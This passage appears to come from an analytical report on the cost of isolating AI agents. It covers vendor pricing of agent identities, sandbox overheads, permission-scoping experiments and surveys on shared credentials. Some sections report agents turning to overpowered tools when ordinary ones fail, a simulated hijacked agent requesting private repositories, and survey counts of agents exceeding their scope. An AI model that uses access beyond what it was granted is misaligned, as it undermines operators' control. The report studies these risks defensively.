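When an engineer spends an hour setting up an identity, the firm loses an hour of other work. But a licence fee is mostly a transfer from one company to another, since one more client probably costs HashiCorp very little to serve.

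Suppose ten agents share one Vault identity. Separating them would take $1,000 of labour a year and prevent $5,000 of expected losses, all of which the firm would bear. HashiCorp would charge $7,875 for the nine additional clients, bringing the firm's total cost to $8,875, so it sensibly keeps the shared identity. But if serving the extra clients costs HashiCorp almost nothing, the two companies together are about $4,000 a year worse off than if the agents had separate identities.

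This problem arises when the vendor prices each identity far above the cost of providing it, even if the firm considers its customers and judges the risk correctly. The vendor still has to pay for developing and supporting the product, but it can raise that money without penalising isolation.

### Microsoft charges for people instead

Microsoft does this with Agent 365, its product for managing agents. In June 2026 it cost $15 per user a month on its own, and Microsoft also included it in a $99 package called Microsoft 365 E7. Agents need no licences of their own, and one licensed employee can manage a large number of them. The example firm would pay $300 a month if 20 employees needed licences and $15,000 if all 1,000 did. Either way, it would pay the same for 50 agent identities as for five. Separate virtual machines for the agents cost extra.

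Microsoft's cloud customers get agent identities and a registry of their agents without an Agent 365 licence, and their administrators can block or delete an agent. Microsoft charges for lifecycle governance (managing an agent's access from creation to retirement), conditional access (rules on when an agent may log in) and threat detection. It lists audit logs under both the free and the paid features. The example firm could give each of its 50 agents an identity and switch any of them off at no extra charge, but would have to pay for the tools most likely to stop or notice a thief using an agent's credentials.

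The paid features also require a more expensive base licence, which for office workers is Microsoft 365 E5 or two of Microsoft's separate security packages. Microsoft describes a company with 5,000 users on the cheaper E3 licence, 1,000 on E5 and 2,500 frontline workers with the required security packages. The company can buy Agent 365 for the last two groups but not for the 5,000 on E3. If the example firm used E3, conditional access for its agents would cost $15 a month, plus an upgrade, for each person who needed a licence. That could well exceed Vault's fees, although the fiftieth agent identity would still add nothing to the cost.

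### The ban on multiplexing

Per-user pricing gives companies a reason to make many users look like one. Suppose 300 employees at the example firm send requests to a purchasing agent through an internal web page that connects under one licensed user's name. Microsoft calls pooling services in this way to reduce the number of licences "multiplexing", and forbids it. If the agent uses the paid features, the firm still needs 300 licences.

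Microsoft relies on the contract to enforce the rule and concedes that customers can see only to a limited extent which employees use which agents, so a firm could easily break the rule without knowing.

The ban protects Microsoft's revenue but does little for isolation. The firm could buy all 300 licences and still send every request through one account. It could also let ten agents share an identity without breaking the rule, because Microsoft doesn't charge for agents.

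HashiCorp has a similar rule for two of its other products: Boundary, which controls access to servers, and Vault Radar, which searches for exposed secrets. Customers may not use service accounts to "artificially reduce" the number of users they pay for. HashiCorp's definition of a Vault client contains no such rule, and Zamora Carreras treats grouping as a decision for the customer.

If HashiCorp banned grouping in Vault, the example firm would owe $3,646 a month for its 50 agents whether or not it separated them. Sharing identities would no longer reduce its fees, so the firm might as well isolate the agents. But it could lower the bill by taking some agents out of Vault and putting their keys in configuration files, which would be less secure than sharing a Vault identity.

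### What happened when Salesforce cut its price

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records. Companies connect it to other tools, such as a marketing program that updates thousands of records a day, and each connection has to log in as a Salesforce user. Before 2023, giving a connection its own user usually required another full licence, like the one a salesperson needs.

Salesforce wrote in a guide for administrators that many organisations ran connected tools on the system administrator's own licence. A marketing program connected this way could delete records, reset passwords and log in as any user. If the administrator left or changed passwords, every connection under that account broke, sometimes without anyone noticing for a while. Salesforce recommended a dedicated user with minimal permissions, but acknowledged that the cost of another licence and the setup work could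 "seem daunting".

O'Leary, a consultant, writes in *How to Set Up Free API Only Integration Users* that companies with little money used one login for both a connected tool and a manager or administrator. O'Leary calls shared logins "fraught with peril" but says people use them anyway "because Salesforce licenses are expensive". Most companies also didn't know that giving the tool its own user was the recommended practice, so price may not have been the only cause.

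In March 2023 Salesforce introduced a cheaper licence for connections between systems. It lets a program exchange data but doesn't give access to Salesforce's ordinary screens. Doroftei (2023) reported in *Salesforce Release 5x Free Integration User Licenses* that customers on the three main business editions received five of these licences free and could buy more for $10 a month each. Doroftei thought there should no longer be any reason to use one account for several connections.

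Several readers who commented on Doroftei's article could not find the new licence in their systems because Salesforce was releasing it gradually. One warned that switching an existing user to it removed all of that user's permission sets. Others couldn't read basic account records until they found the right combination of licence and permissions, and one needed access to event logs that the new licence did not allow. In September 2024, more than a year after other readers posted a workaround, someone asked what use the licence was if it could not read contacts.

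The comments show that much of the work remained after the fee was removed, and that the change added a migration for companies with existing connections. They can't establish how common these problems were, because people with problems are more likely to comment.

Neither Salesforce nor the two articles give figures for how many companies shared accounts before or after the change. Salesforce could test whether price mattered by comparing companies with five or fewer connections, for which separate licences became free, with companies that had 20 and still had to pay for most of them. If the companies with fewer connections separated them much faster, price was probably an important reason for sharing. Without that comparison, the evidence comes from people who know the product well, who agree that the price encouraged sharing but can't show how much sharing fell.

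The free allowance would also save little for a company with many agents. If each of the example firm's 50 agents used one of these licences, the firm would pay for 45 of them, or $5,400 a year, whereas five licences shared among the agents would still be free.

### Free certificates and free logs

Web certificates provide better before-and-after data. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the right website and encrypt the connection. Website owners often used to buy certificates and install them by hand. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in December 2015, issues them for free and lets servers obtain and renew them automatically.

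In February 2020, Let's Encrypt reported that the share of web pages loaded over encrypted connections had risen from 58% to 81% since June 2017. Over the same period, it went from serving 46 million websites to 192 million, while its annual budget grew only from $2.61 million to about $3.35 million. Its annual cost per website fell from about six cents to less than two.

The lower price was one of several causes of the switch to encryption. In 2018, Google's Chrome browser began to label all unencrypted pages "Not secure", which gave website owners another reason to switch. Automatic renewal also removed much of the labour, and the figures don't show how much of the effect came from this and how much from the price. For agent identities, reducing both the price and the labour may matter more than reducing either alone. Let's Encrypt removed the fee and most of the work, while Salesforce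 removed the fee but left administrators to work out the permissions.

Microsoft's 2023 decision about security logs is closer to the division between free and paid features in Agent 365. That June, the US State Department discovered that hackers had been reading its email in Microsoft's cloud. It noticed because it paid for a premium log that recorded when someone opened a message. Customers on the standard plan did not get that log. The hackers had also broken into more than 20 other organisations.

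In July 2023, under pressure from US officials, Microsoft announced that it would include this log and others at no extra charge. It also began keeping standard logs for 180 days instead of 90, and continued to charge for longer storage. The change gave more customers the evidence they would need to spot a similar attack, but there seems to be no public count of attacks found this way. The change also shows that a vendor can quickly move a security feature out of a paid plan when an important customer insists.

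### Prices that would not penalise isolation

A vendor can remove the penalty on separate identities by charging for something that does not grow when a company separates its agents. Agent 365 is priced per employee, and part of Vault's revenue already comes from per-server charges. GitLab charges for each secret a customer stores in its secrets manager and each time a program fetches one.

When a vendor charges per secret, separate identities can cost very little more than shared ones. CostBench lists Amazon's secrets manager at $0.40 per secret a month. If each of the example firm's 50 agents had its own credentials for three systems, the firm would store 150 secrets and pay $60 a month. If the ten agents in each group all used the same three systems, sharing credentials within each group would reduce this to 15 secrets and save $54 a month. If every agent used different systems, sharing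 would save nothing because the firm would still need 150 secrets.

Charging for each fetch would discourage short-lived credentials, because an agent that collects a new credential for every task fetches far more often than one that keeps the same key for a year. A vendor could avoid this by charging according to how long credentials last, so that 24 one-hour credentials cost about the same as one that lasts a day. Vault's newer counts, which adjust for duration, may work similarly.

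Vendors that want to keep charging per identity could offer a larger free allowance. An allowance of one free agent identity for every 20 employee licences would cover all 50 of the example firm's agents. It would need to include the basic means of keeping agents apart: separate identities, narrow permissions, logs and a way to revoke access. Vendors could still charge for tools that analyse the logs or look for attacks.

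Vendors would have to recover the lost revenue some other way. Suppose a vendor with Vault's prices has two customers the size of the example firm. One has 50 separate identities and pays $3,646 a month, while the other has five shared ones and pays $365. The vendor could collect the same total by charging each customer $2,005, or about $2 per employee. The customer with separate identities would save $1,641 a month, and the other would pay $1,641 more. If the customer paying more left, the vendor would lose half its revenue. It could reduce this risk by changing prices only when contracts renew, as Microsoft did with the licence requirements for Agent 365.

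Some vendors have more reason than others to stop charging for agent identities. GitHub and Microsoft sell licences for people, so they can give agents free identities and still earn money from those licences. Infisical, and Vault under its per-client contracts, depend much more on charging per identity, and their income will grow as customers deploy more agents. They may keep that charge until enough customers switch to free software or to a competitor that prices differently.

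Without waiting for that, a large customer could negotiate a fixed fee for any number of agent identities, though its negotiators would have to ask for one instead of trying to reduce the number of identities.

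## Measured costs of separate runtimes and narrow permissions

A separate runtime uses extra memory and takes time to start, and narrow permissions sometimes stop an agent from doing work it should do. Researchers have found that separate runtimes add little expense for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a language model, unless the company pays for idle machines. Narrow permissions can be more disruptive. In the most direct test, nearly a quarter of legitimate tasks lost a permission they needed.

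### What neighbouring agents share

Programs rely on the operating system's kernel to open files, start other programs and use the network. Ordinary processes on one server share its kernel and, unless restricted, its files and network. A container gives each agent its own view of files, processes and network, but all containers on a server still share the kernel, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to move from one container to another.

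gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), it handles most of the container's requests itself, which reduces exposure to flaws in the real kernel. It doesn't necessarily make private copies of files stored on the server, though, so information can still leak between neighbours that use the same files.

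A virtual machine gives each agent its own kernel. An attacker has to break out of the program that runs the virtual machine before reaching the server. Firecracker runs stripped-down virtual machines that start faster than full ones. *SideKernel* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, E2B and Vercel among the companies that use it to run code they don't trust. Virtual machines still share physical processors. Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nanvix* that cloud providers can't safely put different customers on closely linked processor cores, because one customer might infer what the other is doing.

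### Start-up time and speed

Segarra and colleagues timed how long a small web program took to answer its first request, including the time to create its runtime. They repeated this 1,000 times for each type of runtime. They also timed requests to the program once it was running. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) gives start-up times for a similar set of runtimes.

| Runtime | Start-up, Segarra and colleagues | Start-up, *Goldilocks Isolation* | Later requests, Segarra and colleagues |
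|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | – | 0.12 ms |
| Docker container | – | 570 ms | – |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 680 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker | 1,055 ms | 2,422 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 ms | – | – |

A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine that has already started. The ranking of the runtimes is more reliable than the individual startup times, which depend on the hardware and on what counts as started. Each paper also presents a competitor to Firecracker, so its researchers had little reason to tune Firecracker for speed.

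These delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to respond. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running in gVisor, puts a model call at 500 to 3,000 ms. gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to opening a network connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. If the example firm's support agent makes ten model calls of 1.5 seconds each to answer a ticket, the calls take 15 seconds. Starting a new Firecracker machine for the ticket would add about one second, which a customer waiting for an email would not notice.

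The delay matters more for a coding agent that gets a new runtime for every command. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) notes that such agents may run dozens of short commands a minute. Based on the times Segarra and colleagues measured, 30 commands would take about 32 seconds longer in new Firecracker machines and about two seconds longer in machines restored from snapshots.

Wang and Zheng's own tool, Sandlock, restricts an ordinary Linux process instead of creating a container or a virtual machine. In their tests, Sandlock added about 5 ms to a trivial command, and Docker took 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. Redis, an in-memory database, handled about as many requests per second under Sandlock as with no sandbox, but about 76% as many in Docker.

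These results come from one small workstation. In another test, Docker added no delay to a network round trip, while Sandlock increased it from 20 to 55 microseconds when checking the destination of each message. Sandlock also leaves the kernel shared, so Wang and Zheng still recommend virtual machines for servers whose users may attack one another.

Sharing a kernel can itself slow an agent down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes a test in which researchers ran one program for 80 minutes and gradually added seven neighbours that made heavy use of memory. The program slowed down as neighbours were added when it ran in an ordinary container, but not when it ran in a Firecracker machine. In gVisor it was slower from the start.

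### Why operators put agents together

Memory gives operators a stronger reason to share than start-up time does. Segarra and colleagues filled a gigabyte of memory with copies of their web program. Their ratios imply that roughly 15 ordinary processes fit in the memory of one Firecracker virtual machine restored from a snapshot. The program was tiny, so most of the difference was the virtual machine's fixed overhead. The ratio would be smaller for a real agent that needs several hundred megabytes of its own.

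Agents also leave much of their memory idle. *TideSand* (2026) found that agents use the processor in short bursts but hold their memory between bursts. A server can run another agent on the idle processor, but the waiting agent's memory stays occupied, so operators look for ways to fit more agents into the same memory. One compromise is to run several containers inside one virtual machine. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) found that this saves memory when the containers run the same function, and suggests it for settings where the containers are mutually trusted.

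The design of MCP servers also encourages co-location. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that a local MCP server starts as a child process of the application that uses it. The two therefore run on the same machine by default. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that MCP servers often have broad access to the machine they run on.

*AgentX* (2025) explains that MCP servers normally run continuously, so each separate copy uses memory even when no agent is using it. Some servers also remember earlier requests in a session. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes how an operator who spreads these servers over several machines has to send each session's later requests to the machine that holds its history.

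*WEFT* (2026) measures the savings from sharing with MegaMCP, a service that runs MCP servers for many agents at once while they train. Fifty sessions in one process used 95.7% less memory than 50 sessions in separate processes. For 52 servers in eight processes, the saving was 77.6%. When 100 tasks started from cold, the median wait for the first tool call fell from 10.5 seconds to 4.8 seconds.

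MegaMCP gives each session its own database, files and access token, and checks a server's code for effects on the rest of the process before letting sessions share a process. But an attacker who gained control of a shared process could probably reach every session in it. The measured savings come from training runs with many similar sessions at the same time, so a company with 50 different agents would probably save less.

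A large percentage can still mean a small bill. The prototype in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) isolates MCP servers call by call, and each additional isolated environment takes about 12 MB of memory. If each of the example firm's 50 agents used three MCP servers, the 150 separate environments would need about 1.8 GB, a small part of one server's memory. All 780 test calls to existing MCP servers succeeded, although the server for Git, which tracks changes to code, would not start until the researchers relaxed a restriction on one file.

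### A container for each tool service

Agyn, an open-source platform for running agents, separates an agent from its tools. It starts a new instance of an agent for each conversation (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026, *Agyn*). The agent runs in one container, and each of its MCP servers runs in its own container, with separate files and processes. Agyn gives each secret only to the container that needs it and never to the one that runs the agent.

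The example firm's support agent would have three such neighbours, one each for the customer database, the email system and the code repository. An attacker who took over the email service would not find the database key in it. Hijacking the agent would not let an attacker copy any of the three keys, but the attacker could still use the agent to request customer records from the database service.

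The containers share a local network connection, so a compromised service could try to send requests to the others. They may also share a kernel, because Agyn lets the operator decide whether to use a stronger runtime.

To limit the resources all these containers use, Agyn starts an instance when a message arrives and by default stops it after five idle minutes. It keeps the agent's files for the next message but deletes its network identity. Benkovich and Valkov, whose company makes Agyn, give no measurements of the memory or delay that the extra containers add.

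### The virtual machine bill

Microsoft rents Windows virtual machines for agents that need a full desktop or a browser. Agent 365's per-user licence does not cover these machines, which each cost $0.40 per hour of use. The example firm could give each of its 50 agents its own machine or run ten agents on each of five machines.

| Arrangement | Machine-hours a month | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
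| 50 separate machines, always on (730 hours) | 36,500 | $14,600 |
| 5 shared machines, always on (730 hours) | 3,650 | $1,460 |
| 50 separate machines, 44 hours each | 2,200 | $880 |

Separate machines that run continuously cost $157,680 a year more than shared ones. That would be a poor purchase for the firm in the earlier worked example, which would do best to spend about $145,000 on all its protection if it bore the whole loss from a breach. But if each agent works only two hours a day, 22 days a month, separate machines cost less than five shared machines that run all month. They stay cheaper until each agent works more than 73 hours a month, a tenth of the time.

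If the firm also turns off the shared machines when they are idle, sharing saves money only when agents work at the same time. If the ten agents on each machine never overlap, each machine runs for 440 hours and the five machines cost $880, the same as 50 separate ones. If all ten always work at once, each machine runs for 44 hours and the five cost $88.

Most firms would fall in between. If each agent is busy at random for a quarter of a 176-hour working month, each shared machine runs for about 166 hours, and the five shared machines cost $332 a month in total. Separate machines would cost $548 a month more, or about $11 per agent. This assumes that one machine can handle up to ten agents at once. If the firm needed a larger machine, sharing would save less.

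Separate machines also cost more if they don't stop promptly. If each agent works in ten-minute sessions and its machine stays on for five minutes after each one, as an Agyn instance would by default, the bill for 50 machines rises from $880 to $1,320. If the same work came as widely spaced one-minute tasks, the bill would be $5,280, and five machines that never stopped would be much cheaper. A shorter timeout would reduce the waste, but agents would have to wait for their machines to start more often.

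### How often narrow permissions block legitimate work

Narrow permissions need very little computing. Their main drawback is the work they block, and measuring this requires tasks whose correct permissions are known. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) presents 600 such tasks. A language model wrote requests from employees in six departments of an invented software company. In a separate step, a model listed which of 15 permissions each request needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. An expert review of 60 tasks agreed closely with these labels, with a score of 0.917 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

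Noyan used the dataset to test a method for limiting permissions in a second paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks as a classifier that predicts which permissions a request needs before the agent starts. The agent receives a permission only if the classifier predicts it and the department's role allows it. Noyan tested this on the other 100 tasks and gave each permission one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31 points across all 15 permissions.

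| | Points removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |

With both in place, an agent held an average of 4.85 points, of which only about half a point was unnecessary for the task. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the system should not have removed, and a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The baseline was an agent with every permission, so a more relevant figure from Noyan for a company that already limits agents by role is that the classifier removed 78.3% of the points left by role limits.

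Noyan also gave the classifier's job to Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, with six examples. At the same settings and without role limits, Haiku left 14% of tasks without a permission they needed, compared with 21% for the small classifier. But it granted more excess access, at 0.91 points per task compared with 0.53. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for a system to be ready for companies: it should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission, and it should have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

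A further set of rules banned dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. While the classifier was working, these rules removed no additional access. Noyan then removed the classifier to simulate an attacker bypassing it. Without it, the rules cut three departments' access by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one of the two permissions in the banned pair. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use both permissions would have allowed those 56 tasks, but Noyan did not test one.

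Noyan did not compare the delays directly either. Published benchmarks suggest that Haiku takes 0.6 to 1 second to start answering and that a small classifier takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Since the check happens once per task, either delay would be minor for most agents.

Waiting for a person takes much longer. Suppose the support agent handles 200 tasks a day and 23% of them need a permission it lacks. If an employee spends 30 seconds on each of these 46 tasks, as in the earlier example of approving emails, the firm pays about $3,800 a year, compared with $17,000 for approving all 200. The delay may affect customers more than the expense affects the firm, because 46 of them a day would have to wait until the employee got to their request.

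### What agents do when an ordinary tool fails

An agent can also use less access by choosing less powerful tools. In the test of privilege labels described earlier, Parkinson and colleagues compared agents with labels, with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool, with both, and with neither. Each ordinary tool failed on its first call, while the powerful tools always worked. The results for the five larger models follow.

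| Model | Finished without a powerful tool: neither | Labels | Instruction | Both | Finished at all: neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% | 92.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% | 66.7% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

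The instruction had a larger effect than the labels on all five models, probably in part because it also told them to retry a failed tool. Using both lowered the task completion rates of Qwen and Kimi by about five percentage points but raised DeepSeek's. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported that all three had failed and stopped. It rarely used excess power, but a company would need someone to finish most of Claude's tasks.

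Labels don't need to be very accurate. In a smaller test on two local models, replacing 30% of the privilege scores with random numbers left most of the effect. Labelling is also quick, since a language model drafted labels for all 3,264 tools in a single pass. An independent rater checked 150 of the tools and agreed with the labelled type of access for 82% of them.

Much of the unnecessary use of powerful tools came from failures of the ordinary ones. Two smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks when every tool worked the first time, and in 70.4% and 87.7% when the ordinary tools failed first. A company could therefore reduce the use of powerful tools by making the ordinary ones more reliable. It could also remove the powerful tools, but the agent would then be stuck if the ordinary tools stayed broken.

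### Asking people to approve access

Parkinson and colleagues designed their privilege budget partly to reduce the number of approvals. Users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, according to a report they cite. It isn't possible to tell from the approval rate alone whether most of the requests were harmless or the users had stopped reading them.

In the simulated attack described earlier, the hijacked agent keeps requesting access to private repositories after its budget can no longer cover them. The owner gets a single request for 22 repositories instead of 22 separate questions, although the task only involves summarising public bug reports. This should be easier to recognise as an attack, but nobody has tested whether owners make better decisions when requests are combined.

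The design would also delay or block some legitimate work. An agent that had read both private code and text from strangers could not publish anything in the same session, so moving private code to a public repository would need an exception from the owner. In the simulation, unanswered requests expire after 30 minutes. Parkinson and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers for illustration, so the results are not estimates of how many tasks would be blocked, how long they would wait or how many approvals a real company would need.

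### How well synthetic tasks represent company work

Noyan's invented company is more orderly than most real ones. A model wrote the requests and another step labelled them, both using the same written policy. When 46 requests needed access that the policy didn't allow the department, Noyan revised the policy and the dataset together until only three such conflicts remained. The classifier was also trained on tasks produced in the same way as those in its test. Real employees make vaguer requests, and their tasks may change along the way, which the dataset leaves out. A company that adopted the classifier without training it on its own tasks should probably expect it to block more than 23% of them. Even for tasks like Noyan's, the true rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 32%, because the sample had only 100 tasks.

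The support agent is an especially poor match. The dataset covers agents that act for an employee and excludes those that work on their own, as the support agent does when a ticket arrives at night. The classifier also relies on the task description, which here comes from a customer, so an attacker could word a ticket to seem to require more access. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would then grant too much, leaving only the role limits and the banned combinations to restrain the agent.

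By contrast, the rate of misuse in Parkinson and colleagues' tasks is probably higher than a company would see, because the ordinary tools in those tasks fail on every first call and agents are always offered three overpowered alternatives. The test is better suited to comparing labels with instructions than to predicting how often a company's agents will misuse powerful tools.

Some of Noyan's comparisons should also be more reliable than the exact percentages. Role limits leave so much unnecessary access because each department does many kinds of work, as real departments do.

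Before enforcing tighter permissions, a company can measure how often they would block its agents' tasks. In the observe-only mode that Noyan describes, agents keep the access their role allows while the system records each action it would have blocked. If the example firm ran this mode for a month, it could count the legitimate tickets that the tighter permissions would have interrupted. Its agents would have no extra protection during that month, but no customer would have to wait because of a blocked action.

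## What surveys say about shared credentials and excess permissions

Surveys are the main source on how many companies isolate their agents. In surveys published in 2026, most respondents said agents had more access than they should, and sharing credentials was common. Depending on the survey, between 22% and 54.5% of companies give agents their own identities, and between 47% and 88% have had an incident involving an agent. Differences in the questions explain much, but not all, of the variation.

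### Who paid for the surveys

Companies that sell security products paid for most of the surveys. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and the connections between programs, commissioned a survey of technology executives. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports interviews with security leaders about the AI in their infrastructure. Teleport sells a system for managing the identities of people, machines and agents.

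The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that promotes good security practice, runs vendor-funded surveys. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Token Security, which helps companies find and control their agents, paid for one that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published in April. Both sponsors helped write the questions, and CSA's staff analysed the answers. Strata, another identity company, backed an earlier CSA survey.

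The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed large companies for Cequence Security, which monitors what programs and agents do on a company's systems. Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the sample. The news site VentureBeat runs its own surveys. *The agent security gap* covers June 2026, and *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain* covers a later wave.

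| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Question (paraphrased unless in quotation marks) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance with Strata | Sept–Oct 2025 | 285 | Which credentials do agents use, or will they use? | 44% static API keys, 43% usernames and passwords |
| Gravitee | Dec 2025 | 750 or 919, US and UK | Does the firm treat agents as independent identities? | 22% yes |
| | | | Has it "experienced or suspected" an agent-related incident in 12 months? | 88% yes |
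| Teleport | Dec 2025 | 205, US | How does AI's access compare with that of a human doing the same task? | 70% more access |
| | | | Has the firm had an AI-related incident? | 35% confirmed, 24% suspected |
| Cloud Security Alliance with Aembit | Jan 2026 | 228 | Which identities do agents use? (several answers) | 52% workload identities, 43% shared service accounts, 31% human identities |
| Cloud Security Alliance with Token Security | Jan 2026 | 418 | Has the firm had an agent-related incident in 12 months? | 65% yes |
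| VentureBeat, second quarter | June 2026 | 107 firms with over 100 employees | How does the firm manage agents' identities? (several answers) | 32% a separate identity for every agent |
| | | | Has it had an incident or near-miss? | 54% yes |
| | | | Does it isolate its highest-risk agents? | 30% yes |
| VentureBeat, third quarter | 2026 | About 110 firms (estimate) | The same three topics | 49%, 53% and 18% |
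| EMA for Cequence Security | Published Aug 2026 | 202, at firms with 1,000 or more employees | Does the firm require unique identities for agents? | 54.5% require and enforce them |
| | | | Has an agent acted outside its intended scope? | 65% yes |

Each sponsor emphasized findings that match its products. Aembit highlighted agents that borrow identities, and Token Security highlighted the 82% of companies that had discovered agents they had not known about. Cequence stressed that companies check permissions at the wrong time, and said that identity was not the only problem. The figures may still be right, since a company that sells a remedy may know where to look for the problem, but the sponsors had a say in which problems the researchers asked about.

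Accounts of Gravitee's survey give different sample sizes. IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) reports that the polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed 500 people in the United States and 250 in Britain, all in senior technology jobs at firms with more than 250 employees. An article excerpted in OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* puts the sample at 919 "executives and practitioners". Both give an incident rate of 88%.

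Gravitee also seems to have confused one of its headline figures. Its announcement says that 47% of agents are not monitored. Quinn, in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of ‘Going Rogue’*, reports that companies do monitor an average of 47% of their agents, which would leave 53% unmonitored.

### How precise the figures are

If VentureBeat's 107 firms were a random sample, its 54% incident rate would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 107), or about 9 percentage points. In 95% of random samples of that size, the result would be within about 9 points of the true rate. On the same assumption, the margin would be about 7 points for EMA's 54.5% and about 3 points for Gravitee's 22%.

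These margins cover only random sampling error. VentureBeat describes its respondents as self-selected, and people who have dealt with an incident may be more willing to answer questions about one. If firms with an incident were twice as likely to respond, the reported 54% would reflect a true rate of 37%. If they were half as likely to respond, perhaps because their lawyers advised silence, the true rate would be 70%. A sample of 10,000 firms would shrink the margin to one point but would not reduce this bias.

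Gravitee's estimate that large firms run 3 million agents depends heavily on its respondents being typical. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), Gravitee multiplied the average number of agents its respondents reported, 36.9, by the roughly 85,000 American and British businesses with at least 250 employees. If firms with many agents were more willing to take part, the total is too high.

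### Why the identity figures disagree

EMA's 54.5% is 22.5 points above VentureBeat's second-quarter figure and 32.5 points above Gravitee's. With random samples of these sizes, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 11 points between EMA and VentureBeat, or about 8 points between EMA and Gravitee.

The two surveys differ partly because VentureBeat let respondents choose more than one answer, and some chose answers that contradict each other. About 34 of the 107 firms said that every agent had its own identity, but VentureBeat counted only 22 in that group when it compared incident rates, apparently because the other 12 had also said that some agents shared credentials. Leaving out those 12 lowers the share of firms with a separate identity for every agent from 32% to 21%, almost the same as Gravitee's 22%. The match may be partly luck, because Gravitee asked a vaguer question.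 A firm could treat agents as independent identities in its security policy and still let two of them use the same key.

EMA's survey asked about firms' rules for agent identities. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that 32.2% require unique identities but don't enforce them consistently, in addition to the 54.5% that require and enforce them. Only 3% said that agents share or inherit credentials from user or service accounts, whereas 69% of firms in VentureBeat's second-quarter survey reported sharing somewhere among their agents. EMA's 3% leaves out firms that have a rule but tolerate exceptions, because they would choose the answer about inconsistent enforcement. Up to 45.5% of EMA's firms could therefore have some sharing, even if every firm that reported enforcement was right.

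Some of the firms that said they enforced unique identities on all their agents were probably wrong. In the same survey, 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, so at least a few firms made that claim without being able to list their agents. An executive may know the rule but not which keys engineers have pasted into configuration files.

Respondents' seniority alone cannot explain the gap. EMA surveyed chief information officers, security chiefs and IT directors, while 24% of VentureBeat's respondents were individual contributors and only 11% were top executives. But Gravitee's respondents were about as senior as EMA's and gave the lowest figure.

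Timing may matter more. Gravitee's fieldwork took place in December 2025, and by VentureBeat's third-quarter wave, 49% of firms said they gave each agent a unique identity, which is within sampling error of EMA's 54.5%. Even so, VentureBeat's *Agentic security* reports credential sharing in nearly two-thirds of companies' agent fleets in that wave. The two shares add up to about 114%, so at least 14% of firms must have reported both, and no more than about 35% could have had unique identities and no sharing.

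CSA's survey with Aembit fits the same pattern. It found that 52% of organisations use workload identities (identities issued to programs). These organisations resemble the firms counted in EMA's and VentureBeat's higher figures, but several agents can share one workload identity. Roughly half of companies have some system of separate identities for agents. In probably between a fifth and a third of companies, no agents share credentials.

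### What counts as an incident

The lowest incident rate, 47%, comes from a Cloud Security Alliance survey with Zenity, which sells security tools for agents. In the same survey, 53% of respondents said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and only 8% said that agents never did. The share of companies with a problem could therefore be 47%, 53% or as much as 92%, depending on the question.

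Several surveys separate the more serious or certain cases from the rest.

| Survey | Confirmed or harmful | Near-miss or only suspected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, second quarter | 18% confirmed | 36% near-miss | 54% |
| EMA for Cequence Security | 29% measurable impact | 36% near-miss | 65% |
| Teleport | 35% confirmed | 24% suspected | 59% |

EMA's 29% and 36% must both be shares of all the firms surveyed, because they add up to the total of 65%. TechInformed reports that just over a third of respondents knew of no agent exceeding its scope and 1% were unsure, which accounts for the rest. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) mistakenly describes the 29% as a share of only the firms in which an agent had exceeded its scope.

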